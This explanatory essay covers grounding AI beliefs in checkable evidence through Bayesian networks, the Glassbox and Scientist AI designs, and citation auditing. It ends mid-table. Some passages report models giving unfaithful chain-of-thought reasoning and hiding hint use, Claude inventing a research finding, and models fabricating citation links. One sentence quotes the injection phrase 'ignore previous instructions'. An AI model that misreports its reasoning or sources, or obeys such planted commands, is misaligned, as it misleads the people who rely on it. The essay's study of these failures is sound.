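# Grounding an AI system's beliefs in evidence that people can check

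## Belief networks and what it means to ground a belief

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a graph of statements about the world, with probabilities for how each statement depends on others. Since the 1980s, people have built them to diagnose diseases and to find faults in jet engines and power generators. A user enters the facts of a case, such as a test result, and a standard calculation gives the probability of whichever statement the user asks about. People can inspect the statements, the probabilities and the calculation, so anyone who doubts the answer can look for an error.

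A belief is grounded if a person can trace and check the observations, numbers and calculation behind it. Grounding is different from accuracy, since a tipster who never gives reasons may be right most of the time and a carefully documented estimate may be wrong.

A *hypothesis* is a statement that people want to judge from evidence because they don't yet know whether it is true, such as "this patient has lung cancer." An *observation* is a statement they take as known, such as a measurement or the fact that a radiologist's report contains certain words. The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the observations into account, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) treats both as degrees of belief that depend on the information a person has. Two careful people who know different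 things can therefore give different probabilities of cancer without either making a mistake.

Updating is easiest to follow in *odds*, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then takes one line:

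$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A ratio above 1 raises the belief and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the belief alone, however striking the observation may look. (The logarithm of the ratio, the *weight of evidence*, turns the multiplication into addition.)

### A network with five nodes

Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (second edition, 2010) includes a small medical example, which *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reprints with all its tables. The example is simplified, and its numbers are not a guide to real patients. A patient who is short of breath and worried about lung cancer visits a doctor. The doctor knows that smoking and air pollution raise the risk of cancer, and that a tumour tends to show up on an X-ray.

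The network has five *nodes*: Pollution (low or high), Smoker (yes or no), Cancer (yes or no), X-ray (positive or negative) and Breathlessness (yes or no). *Arrows* run from causes to effects. Pollution and Smoker each have an arrow to Cancer, and Cancer has one to X-ray and one to Breathlessness. The node at the tail of an arrow is the parent of the node at its head. Every node has a *conditional probability table*, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. Pollution and Smoker have no parents, so one number is enough for each: 90% of patients live with low pollution, and 30% smoke. The table for Cancer has four rows.

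| Pollution | Smoker | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 5% |
| High | No | 2% |
| Low | Yes | 3% |
| Low | No | 0.1% |

X-ray and Breathlessness have Cancer as their only parent.

| Observation | Probability with cancer | Probability without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray positive | 90% | 20% |
| Breathless | 65% | 30% |

That makes ten numbers. Without the graph, as Arora and Hazan (2016) point out in *Lecture 13* of a Princeton course that borrows the example, five two-valued variables would need $2^5 - 1 = 31$. The graph saves numbers because the probability of any complete scenario is just the product of one entry from each table:

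$$P(P,S,C,X,B) = P(P)\,P(S)\,P(C \mid P,S)\,P(X \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

Smokers in clean air who have cancer, a positive X-ray and breathlessness therefore make up 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65 of all patients, or about 0.5%.

The product works only because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption that somebody can dispute. There is no arrow between X-ray and Breathlessness, so once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, the X-ray gives no further information about breathing. Statisticians call this conditional independence. There is also no arrow from Smoker to Breathlessness, so in this network smoking can make people breathless only by giving them cancer, which is false. Korb and Nicholson mention that smoking raises the chance of bronchitis, another cause of breathlessness. Among the network's limitations, they list that it leaves out bronchitis and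 tuberculosis and doesn't separate heavy smokers from light ones. A reader who knows no mathematics can find this kind of fault by looking for an arrow that should be there but isn't.

### One update by hand

Before any test, the probability of cancer is the average of the four rows in the cancer table, weighted by how common each kind of patient is:

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.90 \times 0.30 \times 0.03 + 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.001 = 0.0116$$

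So the prior is 1.16%, which is odds of 0.0116/0.9884, or about 1 to 85. The X-ray then comes back positive, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds by 4.5 gives about 1 to 19, or a probability of 5.0%.

People who see "90%" in the X-ray table tend to overestimate how likely cancer is after a positive X-ray. Counting patients shows why. Of 10,000 such patients, 116 have cancer and 9,884 do not. The X-ray is positive for about 105 of the 116, which is the 90%, but it is also positive for a fifth of the others, or 1,977 people. That makes 2,082 positive X-rays, of which only about 5% come from patients with cancer. A positive X-ray therefore raises the probability of cancer more than fourfold, but from a starting point of only 1.16%. A test would need a likelihood ratio of about 85 to bring this patient to even odds.

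Professionals make the same mistake. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because testing 1,000 people yields one true positive and about 50 false ones.

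The survey also gave the practitioners realistic cases and asked them to estimate a probability before the test and another after it. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gave the likelihood ratio that each person's answers implied. For urine cultures the median ratio was 9, which matched the published evidence, yet the practitioners put the probability of infection after a positive culture at 80%, where the evidence supported at most 8.3%. They had started from 20%, when the true figure was 1% or less. For cardiac stress tests the ratio was 21, while the evidence supported 2.0 to 2.7. Similar overestimates can therefore come from a wrong starting probability or a wrong likelihood ratio, and both numbers are needed to tell which. Later work has found the same tendency elsewhere. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports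 estimates above the evidence in every scenario given to 414 doctors in Istanbul, and *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected the prior to some degree.

### Three checks

A doctor can accept the 5% without simply trusting the machine if three checks succeed. First, the doctor confirms each observation, for example that the X-ray report exists, belongs to this patient and records a positive result. Second, the doctor confirms that each number has a stated origin, such as a study, a registry or the judgement of a named expert. Third, the doctor or an independent program redoes the calculation from those observations and numbers and also gets 5%.

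The stated origin of a probability doesn't have to be a good one. An expert's guess is acceptable if it is labeled as a guess, because readers then know what to argue with. The ten numbers above come from a textbook exercise, and anyone who learns that will rightly refuse to apply them to a patient. Lay readers seem to want this information without being prompted. In a user study by Babakov and colleagues, some participants asked where a network's starting probabilities had come from.

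A belief can pass two of the checks and still be unjustified. Suppose the X-ray in the file belongs to another patient with the same surname. The tables are sourced and the arithmetic is right, but the belief about this patient should have stayed at 1.16%. Or suppose the X-ray is the right one and the tables are in order, but the system reports a 90% chance of cancer because it confused the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray. Anyone who redoes the calculation will quickly find the error.

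Bad numbers are harder to catch, and they can do great damage, as they did in the case of Sally Clark. An English court convicted Clark of murdering her two infants (the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003). At the trial, a medical expert took a published estimate of the probability of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, in a family like hers and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The arithmetic was correct, but the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the figure invalid. The calculation needed the probability of a second death given a first, but the expert used the probability of a single death twice, as if deaths within a family were independent. No evidence in the case supported that assumption, and shared genes or a shared home could make a second death much more likely. A belief network of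 the calculation would show two deaths with no arrow or common cause connecting them, and a juror could have asked why.

The letter raises another objection, which would hold even if the figure were correct. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, but the jury had to compare two explanations, and two murders in one family may be even rarer. Two infants are dead under either explanation, so the deaths alone have a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. The judgement has to rest on the two priors and any other evidence.

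*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) follows an older, similar classification for belief networks, which separates explaining the model, the reasoning and the evidence. Explaining the model helps a person check the network's numbers and arrows, and explaining the reasoning helps them check the calculation. Explaining the evidence means finding the causes that best account for the observations, and it assumes the observations are correct. Probability theory cannot establish whether the X-ray report is genuine, because that depends on facts outside the network.

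A belief can pass all three checks and still be wrong. For example, a network that leaves out bronchitis could be fully traceable and still give probabilities that are consistently off. Testing for such errors takes many cases. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true, so about 5% of the patients to whom it assigns a 5% probability of cancer should prove to have it. An opaque program could be well calibrated without anyone being able to see why a particular patient got 5%.

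### From expert systems to fluent prose

Builders of expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field, faced these problems decades ago. In the early 1970s, a simple probabilistic program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain averaged over 90% correct, compared with 65 to 80% for expert physicians. Henrion and colleagues recount that interest still faded, because the interfaces were poor and the method assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that symptoms were independent of each other given that disease. Systems made of if-then rules took over. The best known, MYCIN, advised on bacterial infections and gave each conclusion a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1.

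Certainty factors hid assumptions about priors, though they seemed to spare builders the trouble of finding them. MYCIN used the factors as a stand-in for the relative probability of diseases, which treats every infection as equally common beforehand. Mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph-node biopsy, but one is fairly prevalent and the other rare, and a system that ignores this will overestimate the probability of the rare one. In the lung-cancer example, a hidden prior of 50% would give a posterior of 82% instead of 5% after the same positive X-ray. Henrion and colleagues conclude that every scheme for reasoning under uncertainty makes assumptions about priors and independence, so a designer can only choose whether to write them down.

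The belief networks of the late 1980s stated their probabilities explicitly. PATHFINDER, for lymph-node disease, covered about 60 diseases and used more than 75,000 probabilities. MUNIN, for disorders of nerve and muscle, had about 1,000 nodes, and QMR-BN linked almost 600 diseases to some 4,000 findings. Nobody reads 75,000 probabilities, so a person can inspect a network of that size only by following up a particular doubt, but that can be enough. When a network for treating diseased apple trees gave a result that contradicted its expert's intuition, the analyst went back through the model with the expert, who then changed his mind. Yuan and colleagues note that physicians had been reluctant to use MYCIN and related systems partly because these could not clearly explain their advice, even where the systems' diagnoses were as good as a specialist's or better.

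A current language model can easily do the X-ray sum. On a messier question, where no one has supplied the tables, it answers in fluent prose, with no list of nodes or priors that a reader could inspect. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer, but *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, warns that this text need not be faithful to the process that produced the answer. It describes a test in which someone changes the factors in the question that the chain of thought presents as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites more recent work in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by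 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

If a written argument contains its observations, numbers and calculation, a person can check it even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it did not cause the model's answer, just as one can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Most prose leaves out some of that material. And if the model's conclusion came from somewhere else, one sound argument is no reason to expect the next to be sound.

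### The Glassbox proposal

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, which puts a belief network between a language model and its user. The network, rather than the language model, computes the answer, and people fix the network's structure before the case arrives. Leonelli objects to the usual explanation methods because they work after the fact, using a second procedure to approximate what an opaque model did. Their explanation can change when the prediction has not, and someone who refutes it has refuted only the approximation.

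Leonelli describes three layers. In the governance layer, domain experts, legal authorities or auditors choose the nodes, arrows and priors, and set the rules for revising them. In the inference layer, a language model reads the documents and proposes values for the nodes. The network checks whether the values are consistent with each other and, if they aren't, prompts the model again with a narrower question. It then computes the posterior, which a language model turns into readable text. The accountability layer keeps the full trace for appeal and review, so a person who loses a case can challenge a specific node or arrow.

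The worked example is a hypothetical application for a state benefit. The model extracts a confident signal that the applicant is unemployed and a weak signal of regular income. Because these signals conflict, the network flags the income node, and the model rereads only the bank statements, contracts and similar documents.

| Node | Language model's extraction | Network's assessment | Posterior |
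|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Unemployed, high confidence | Coherent | 0.91 |
| Income received | Unclear, low confidence | Flagged, asked again | – |
| Residency status | Confirmed resident | Coherent | 0.97 |
| Contribution record | 18 months confirmed | Coherent | 0.88 |
| Income received, second pass | Not received | Coherent | 0.83 |
| Eligibility | – | Inferred | 0.87 |

An applicant could contest the 18 months of contributions directly. An auditor could check the last row, which puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87. If the law required all four conditions, that probability could not exceed the probability of the least certain condition, which is 0.83. The 0.87 could still be right if the eligibility table assigns some probability of eligibility to applicants who miss a condition, but a reader would need that table to find out.

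Leonelli is firm that the language model's output should not enter the network as settled fact, because the network would then inherit every misreading. It should enter as *virtual evidence*, a likelihood ratio that shifts a node without fixing it. The lung-cancer network shows the effect. Suppose a language model reads the radiologist's report and classes it as positive, and suppose (the number is only for illustration) that it is nine times likelier to do so when the X-ray really is positive than when it is negative. The likelihood ratio for cancer is then

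$$\frac{0.90 \times 9 + 0.10 \times 1}{0.20 \times 9 + 0.80 \times 1} = \frac{8.2}{2.6} \approx 3.2$$

and the posterior comes to 3.6%, compared with 5.0% when the doctor has confirmed the X-ray personally.

A language model's internal scores range over words, and Leonelli concedes that nobody has a principled way to turn them into likelihood ratios for nodes, such as the nine above. There is also no rule for when the network should stop sending the model back to reread. Leonelli lists this "probabilistic interface" as one of five open problems. Another is semantic grounding, which means matching ordinary language to nodes. A file may show that someone is out of work through a direct statement, a denial or a pattern of bank payments, and an extraction step that keeps missing the relevant wording can reverse a relationship in the network without any visible sign of error.

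The remaining problems are as much about people as about mathematics. A structure learned from past benefit decisions would reproduce what officials did, which may differ from what the statute requires. Somebody has to decide what happens when experts disagree about an arrow, and how a judge or a patient can audit a graph they did not build. Each new field also needs its own network, and there is no known method for reusing much of the last one. Leonelli warns that a badly specified network produces traces that are coherent but wrong, and that institutions may trust these traces more than a language model's bare answer because they look orderly. This warning applies to grounded beliefs in general.

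Leonelli has not built Glassbox, so it remains an argument about design, with no results yet on whether using it improves people's judgment. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a related method that has been implemented. A language model generates the factors and helps set the parameters, and explicit Bayesian inference combines them, which yields better-calibrated probabilities and a traceable record. This avoids the slow work of convening experts, but the paper acknowledges that biases and hallucinated structure can pass from the language model into the network. A person who traces a number back through the record may therefore find that it came from the language model.

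## Wording hypotheses and observations so that they can be checked

A probability means little until people agree on what the statement means. If a system gives 5% to "the patient has a lung problem", one doctor may think of cancer and another of a lingering cough, and both may accept the number. Without an agreed meaning, they can't determine afterwards whether the statement was true, so they can't test the system's calibration.

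### Statements that two people would settle the same way

A statement needs clearer wording if two people who have all the relevant facts, judging it separately, might disagree about whether it is true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires, at minimum, that a valid statement describe a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" meets this condition. "Hello!" does not because it asserts nothing, and "Red is the best color" does not because it expresses a taste. Adding context can make both valid; the second, for example, could become "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

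People could disagree about whether even the Montreal sentence is true, for example if a few drops fall at the airport and none downtown. "The weather station at Montreal's airport records at least 1 mm of rain on 1 January 2030, local time" leaves much less room for disagreement, because it gives a place, a period, a threshold and a record to consult. The nodes of the lung-cancer network need to be worded just as precisely.

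| Poor wording | What people could disagree about | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| The patient probably has something serious on the lungs. | What counts as serious, and as of when | On 3 March 2026 the patient has a malignant tumour that began in the lung, as a pathologist could confirm from tissue. |
| The patient is a smoker. | Whether someone who quit in January counts | The patient smoked on most days of the year before 3 March 2026. |
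| The X-ray looks bad. | What a bad X-ray looks like | The chest X-ray of 3 March 2026 shows a shadow at least 1 cm across in either lung. |

Each statement must omit the word "probably" because the system gives the probability separately, as a number. Words such as "and" and "therefore" can also be a problem because they can join several claims in one statement. For example, "The patient smokes and therefore has cancer" makes two factual claims and a causal one, and a person who doubts one of them has no way to say which.

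A well-worded hypothesis may still never be settled, for example because no one takes the tissue sample needed to check it. Bengio and colleagues say that hypotheses about people's intentions and beliefs may also never be settled, because we can't observe these directly and can only infer how probable they are.

Precise wording can miss what people care about. If a tumour spread to the lung from elsewhere, the repaired hypothesis is false, even though the patient is gravely ill. The numbers also depend on the wording. The 3% risk for smokers in clean air applies only to smokers as its source defined them. If the source counted only current smokers, a system that includes people who quit years ago is applying the figure to the wrong group.

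A system could instead accept loose wording and spread its belief over the possible readings. Bengio and colleagues want their system to do this whenever a query remains ambiguous, which guards against a confident misreading. But a person who sees a probability of 50% then can't tell from the number alone whether the evidence is balanced or the question is unclear.

### Complete lists and "something else"

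Some questions, such as what is making a patient breathless, have more than two possible answers. A list of hypotheses is *exclusive* if no two can be true together and *exhaustive* if at least one must be true. The probabilities have to add up to 100% only if the list is both. "Lung cancer, bronchitis or tuberculosis" is neither, since a smoker can have cancer and bronchitis at once, and the list omits asthma and heart failure.

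One way to handle the overlap is to list every combination, such as "cancer without bronchitis" and "both". Three diseases give eight combinations, but ten give 1,024. Giving each disease its own yes-or-no node, as the lung-cancer network does for cancer, is usually easier. "Yes" and "no" are exclusive and exhaustive as long as the statement is clear.

Gaps in a list of hypotheses are more dangerous, because the probability that belongs to the missing hypotheses goes to the listed ones. Suppose a doctor gives bronchitis 60%, cancer 10%, tuberculosis 5% and "something else" 25% (all numbers invented), and a test then rules out bronchitis. The other three keep their proportions, so cancer rises to 10/40, or 25%. If the doctor had left out "something else", cancer would rise to 10/15, or 67%, even though the test provided no evidence for cancer in particular.

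It is hard to say how probable an observation would be under "something else", because the entry makes no definite prediction. A rough guess, labelled as one, is still useful. Suppose "something else" starts at 5%, and a new finding has a probability of 1% under every named disease and perhaps 20% under some unnamed one. "Something else" then rises to 51%, so the doctor's list is probably missing a disease.

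No amount of computing removes the need for such an entry. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare the search for good theories to exploring a mountain range with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Explorers can measure the height where they stand, but they can't be sure there isn't a higher peak elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues would give their system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least considers the known ones, but accept that it may miss a better one.

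### Who said it, and whether it is true

Most of what a system reads was written by somebody who may have been wrong. If a radiologist, Dr Lee, writes that a patient's X-ray is positive, the system could store "the X-ray is positive" as an observation, or it could store "Dr Lee's report of 3 March 2026 states that the X-ray is positive", which is a *source report*. The source report remains true even if Dr Lee was looking at another patient's X-ray. When the system stores the source report, "the X-ray is positive" becomes a hypothesis, and later evidence can lower its probability without anyone deleting an observation.

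Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 for separating whether someone wrote a statement from whether it is true. Their example was the sentence "AI will never surpass humans." Finding it in a body of text shows that someone wrote it, which is a poor reason to consider it true. A language model trained only to continue text predicts what people would write. Instructing it to "only make true statements" doesn't fully solve the problem, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model has learned from their text too.

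The proposed alternative is the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how probable statements are without having goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. Its main purpose is to make advanced AI safe, but its way of handling statements would suit any system that weighs evidence.

The design first converts raw text into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a source report ("communication act" in the original terminology), which records who said something, where and when. The examples below come from *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

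| Original text | Record after conversion |
|---|---|
| The Sun revolves around the Earth. | Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. |
| The satellite's motion is governed by Newton's laws. | The engineering team's report used Newtonian mechanics to calculate the trajectory. |
| Global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. | A named source made this claim, in a stated context. |
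| The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. | Unchanged, as a measurement. |

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The 2026 paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as source reports, but it lets the designers give some scientific statements factual status. Anyone checking a belief therefore needs to see who classed each statement as a fact, and why. Instruments can also be wrong, so Vista, a system for NASA's flight controllers, had separate nodes for sensor failures.

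Hypotheses can also be worded as plain factual statements. For example, the system can treat "The X-ray is positive" as a hypothesis and estimate its probability. An observation could have the same wording, so the record has to show whether the statement is a hypothesis or an observation.

Next, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the source reports. Whenever a source asserts X, one of these statements must be "X is true". For Dr Lee's report, the candidates might include "the X-ray is positive", "Dr Lee had another patient's X-ray" and "the software copied a sentence from an older report". Without this rule, a system could explain everything people write by their habits and motives, without ever judging whether they were right.

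Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to be good explanations, since a single fact about a chemical compound can account for papers by many authors in several languages, while an explanation based on habits needs a new habit for each author. Repetition alone should therefore be weak evidence for a claim. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet filled with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, but a system trained on source reports would mostly learn about the people who make it.

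A second component, the Predictor, gives each proposed statement a probability. The system averages over several sets of proposed statements to reach its answer, and it can show these sets to the user. The 2025 paper explains that the steps should be statements instead of free text because the probability of free text depends partly on its phrasing. The probability of a chain of statements is the product of each statement's probability given those before it.

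The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected these intuitive answers to often be more precise but generally impossible to interpret. Anyone who wants a grounded belief has to ask for the explained answer, even if it is sometimes less accurate.

### What a report of an X-ray is worth

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient smokes, but not how polluted the air is at home. The prior probability of cancer is then 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 3.2%. If the doctor is certain that the X-ray is positive, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and that probability rises to about 13%.

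Now suppose the doctor has only a report that the X-ray is positive, and such reports are right 95% of the time, whether the X-ray is positive or negative. A positive report can come from a positive X-ray described correctly or a negative one described wrongly, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.86}{0.23} \approx 3.74$$

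and the posterior is 11.0%. Less reliable reports move the belief less.

| How often the report is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.50 | 13% |
| 95% | 3.74 | 11% |
| 80% | 2.31 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.2% |
| Never | 0.13 | 0.4% |

A report that is right half the time is as uninformative as a coin toss, but one that is always wrong is highly informative, because a "positive" report means the X-ray is negative.

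A single reliability figure doesn't show which errors the source makes. If the radiologist misses 5% of positive X-rays but never calls a negative one positive, a positive report is as strong evidence as a positive X-ray, with a ratio of 4.5. If the radiologist catches every positive but calls 5% of negatives positive, the ratio falls to 3.77. Nearly all the loss in the 95% case therefore comes from false alarms.

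Reliability also varies with the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes this as a core limitation of giving each news outlet or other source one overall rating. Dr Lee may be right about 95% of X-rays and much less reliable about why a patient is short of breath. (Whether the cited document contains the claim at all is a separate question, which audits of citations address.)

"The X-ray is positive" needs its own node because several reports can depend on the same X-ray. Suppose two radiologists, each right 80% of the time, examine it independently and both call it positive. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 2.31 × 2.31 ≈ 5.3, but seeing the X-ray oneself gives only 4.5, and reports about an X-ray can't be stronger evidence than the X-ray itself. In a network where both reports depend on the X-ray node, the combined ratio is 3.6 and the probability of cancer is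 10.7%. More reports can bring the ratio closer to 4.5 but never above it. If the second radiologist copied the first, the probability stays at 7.1%, the same as after one report.

A report of a report is even weaker evidence. If a hospital letter quotes Dr Lee, and the letter and Dr Lee are each right 95% of the time, the letter matches the X-ray in 90.5% of cases (including the few where two errors cancel out). The posterior is then 9.6%.

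A language model that only reads about a source's reliability may not treat it this way. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) added a note to four-option multiple-choice questions, giving a predictor's accuracy and the option it had picked. An accuracy of 25% is no better than chance, so under Bayes's rule the pick should have no effect, and an accuracy of 0% rules that option out. Both models tested, Gemma and Qwen, shifted substantially towards the picked option in both cases. They even shifted more at 1% accuracy than at 5%.

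Models also respond differently to the same stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the source always backed a wrong answer, and the prompt described it as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. On the paper's measure of how often a model followed the wrong cue, Gemma's score rose from 1.3% at a stated reliability of 20% to 58.6% at 90%, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's changed little. The researchers don't say which model trusted the source correctly, because a source described as 90% reliable gives some reason to follow it. Still, the results show that "90% reliable" has no fixed effect in a prompt, whereas anyone can recompute its effect when it is a number in a belief network.

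### Objections to the design

One objection is that a system that processes "torture is wrong" may seem to need a position on whether moral sentences can be true or false, which philosophers dispute. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source report records only that a particular person said the sentence, which everyone can accept. They limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and don't guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truth.

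This reply works for storing such sentences, but the same difficulty arises when the system has to explain them. "X is true" must be a candidate explanation whenever someone asserts X, so someone has to decide whether "torture is wrong" asserts anything. Classing "Red is the best color" as a preference was already a decision of this kind.

Another objection is that outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, nearly everything a system reads is a source report. It would rarely see plain facts about history or politics, so its probability for "X is true" might reflect how often people say X. The authors answer that the rule about explanations gives the system practice in every subject, because it must assign a probability to "X is true" whenever it explains a report of X. They also rely on facts being the most compact explanation of many reports, but they say this premise still needs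 empirical support.

The premise seems weakest for popular errors. If a hundred authors copied a false claim from the same textbook, the copying would explain their agreement about as compactly as the claim being true. The system would need measurements, or knowledge of who copied whom, to tell which explanation is right.

One suggested test compares the system's answers to "X" and to "someone said X". Others check whether paraphrases and translations of a statement get the same probability, and whether the system handles contradictions correctly. These tests would be especially useful on subjects where the training data contained mostly source reports. An auditor could run them all without looking inside the system.

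The hardest objection is that a system may contain knowledge that its statements don't express. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say that their design solves it only in part. The Explainer has to write its reasons as statements, the Predictor's probabilities for those statements feed into the answer, and training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. Training should therefore penalise a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network's internal representations could hold beliefs that its statements cannot express. A person could then check every written step and still not know everything that influenced the probabilities.

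### The missing converter

The design depends on the step that converts raw text into observations and source reports, and nobody has shown that this step works. The 2026 paper specifies it "solely at the level of requirements", without an algorithm. The requirements cover what a record must contain and that doubtful cases should become source reports, but not how a program should handle sarcasm, an anonymous web page or a table of figures with no stated origin. The paper predicts rare errors, and recommends data-quality checks and more caution in the system's answers. It also notes that someone could attack the converter.

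A working converter would also help protect the system from commands that are sometimes hidden in web pages, such as "ignore previous instructions", which can hijack a language model that reads them. The converter would turn such a command into a record that somebody wrote those words, so the system would have no instruction to obey.

The documents used to train current language models come mixed together without information about their source, so the models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested putting each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. The models learned faster and became easier to steer. Scrambled addresses also served the main purpose of grouping documents by source. This shows that a model can use information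 about where a text came from, but a web address doesn't separate what a page claims from what is true.

Explicit warnings have had mixed results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents that began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. The models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked, but training on them could still make the models treat the content as true. The notice weakened this effect only for the most egregious claims.

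That suggests labelling ordinary training text may not provide the benefits of source reports. It is only indirect evidence about the Scientist AI, which would start from an untrained network and learn to estimate the probabilities of statements instead of reproducing documents. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest experiments that further train an existing language model on converted data, and those could run into the same problem.

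Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. No implementation or test of the converter was publicly known by early December 2026. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

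## Checking that a source supports the claim

A belief network treats its reports of what sources say as certain. If a language model misread a source or invented a report, the error affects every probability that depends on that report. A person or a program therefore has to compare each report with its source before the network uses it.

### Four checks

The comparison takes four checks. They go in this order because a failure at one makes the rest pointless.

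1. The source exists.
2. It contains the statement that the system attributes to it.
3. The passage supports the whole claim, including its dates, quantities and conditions.
4. The source was in a position to know.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude, when asked to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written, said it proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper exists, but it is a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and has nothing on memory.

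Failures at the third check are harder to notice. In March 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, gave around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time as the end of that year's Oscars ceremony. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared the claim with the pages the Overview cited. One page did contain "ending around 10:30 p.m. ET", but it was about the 2025 ceremony, so it didn't support the claim about 2026. Xu and colleagues labelled the claim "vague" and counted it as supported, so an audit can miss this kind of error too.

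A similar mistake would change the answer in the lung-cancer network. Suppose a system cites the cancer table for the claim "smokers have a 5% risk of lung cancer". The table's 5% figure applies only to smokers in polluted air. When air quality is unknown, a smoker's risk is 3.2%. Starting from 5% instead of 3.2% raises the calculated probability of cancer after a positive X-ray from 13% to 19%.

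The fourth check is whether the author had good grounds for the claim. Dr Lee examined the X-ray, for example, but may have copied the patient's smoking history from a referral form. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, recommends looking at a source's study design, date, population and institutional authority. Even a reputable source still needs the third check, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether their pages supported the claims.

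### How often citations fail

Checking that a source exists is the easiest step to automate. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems built on models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that vanished before the archive saved it would also count as invented. In a second experiment, they let newer models test their own links and replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the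 test but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of medical answers, also found this, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (May 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. The questions came from a set of 130. A language model judged whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. Five of the models show the pattern.

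| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
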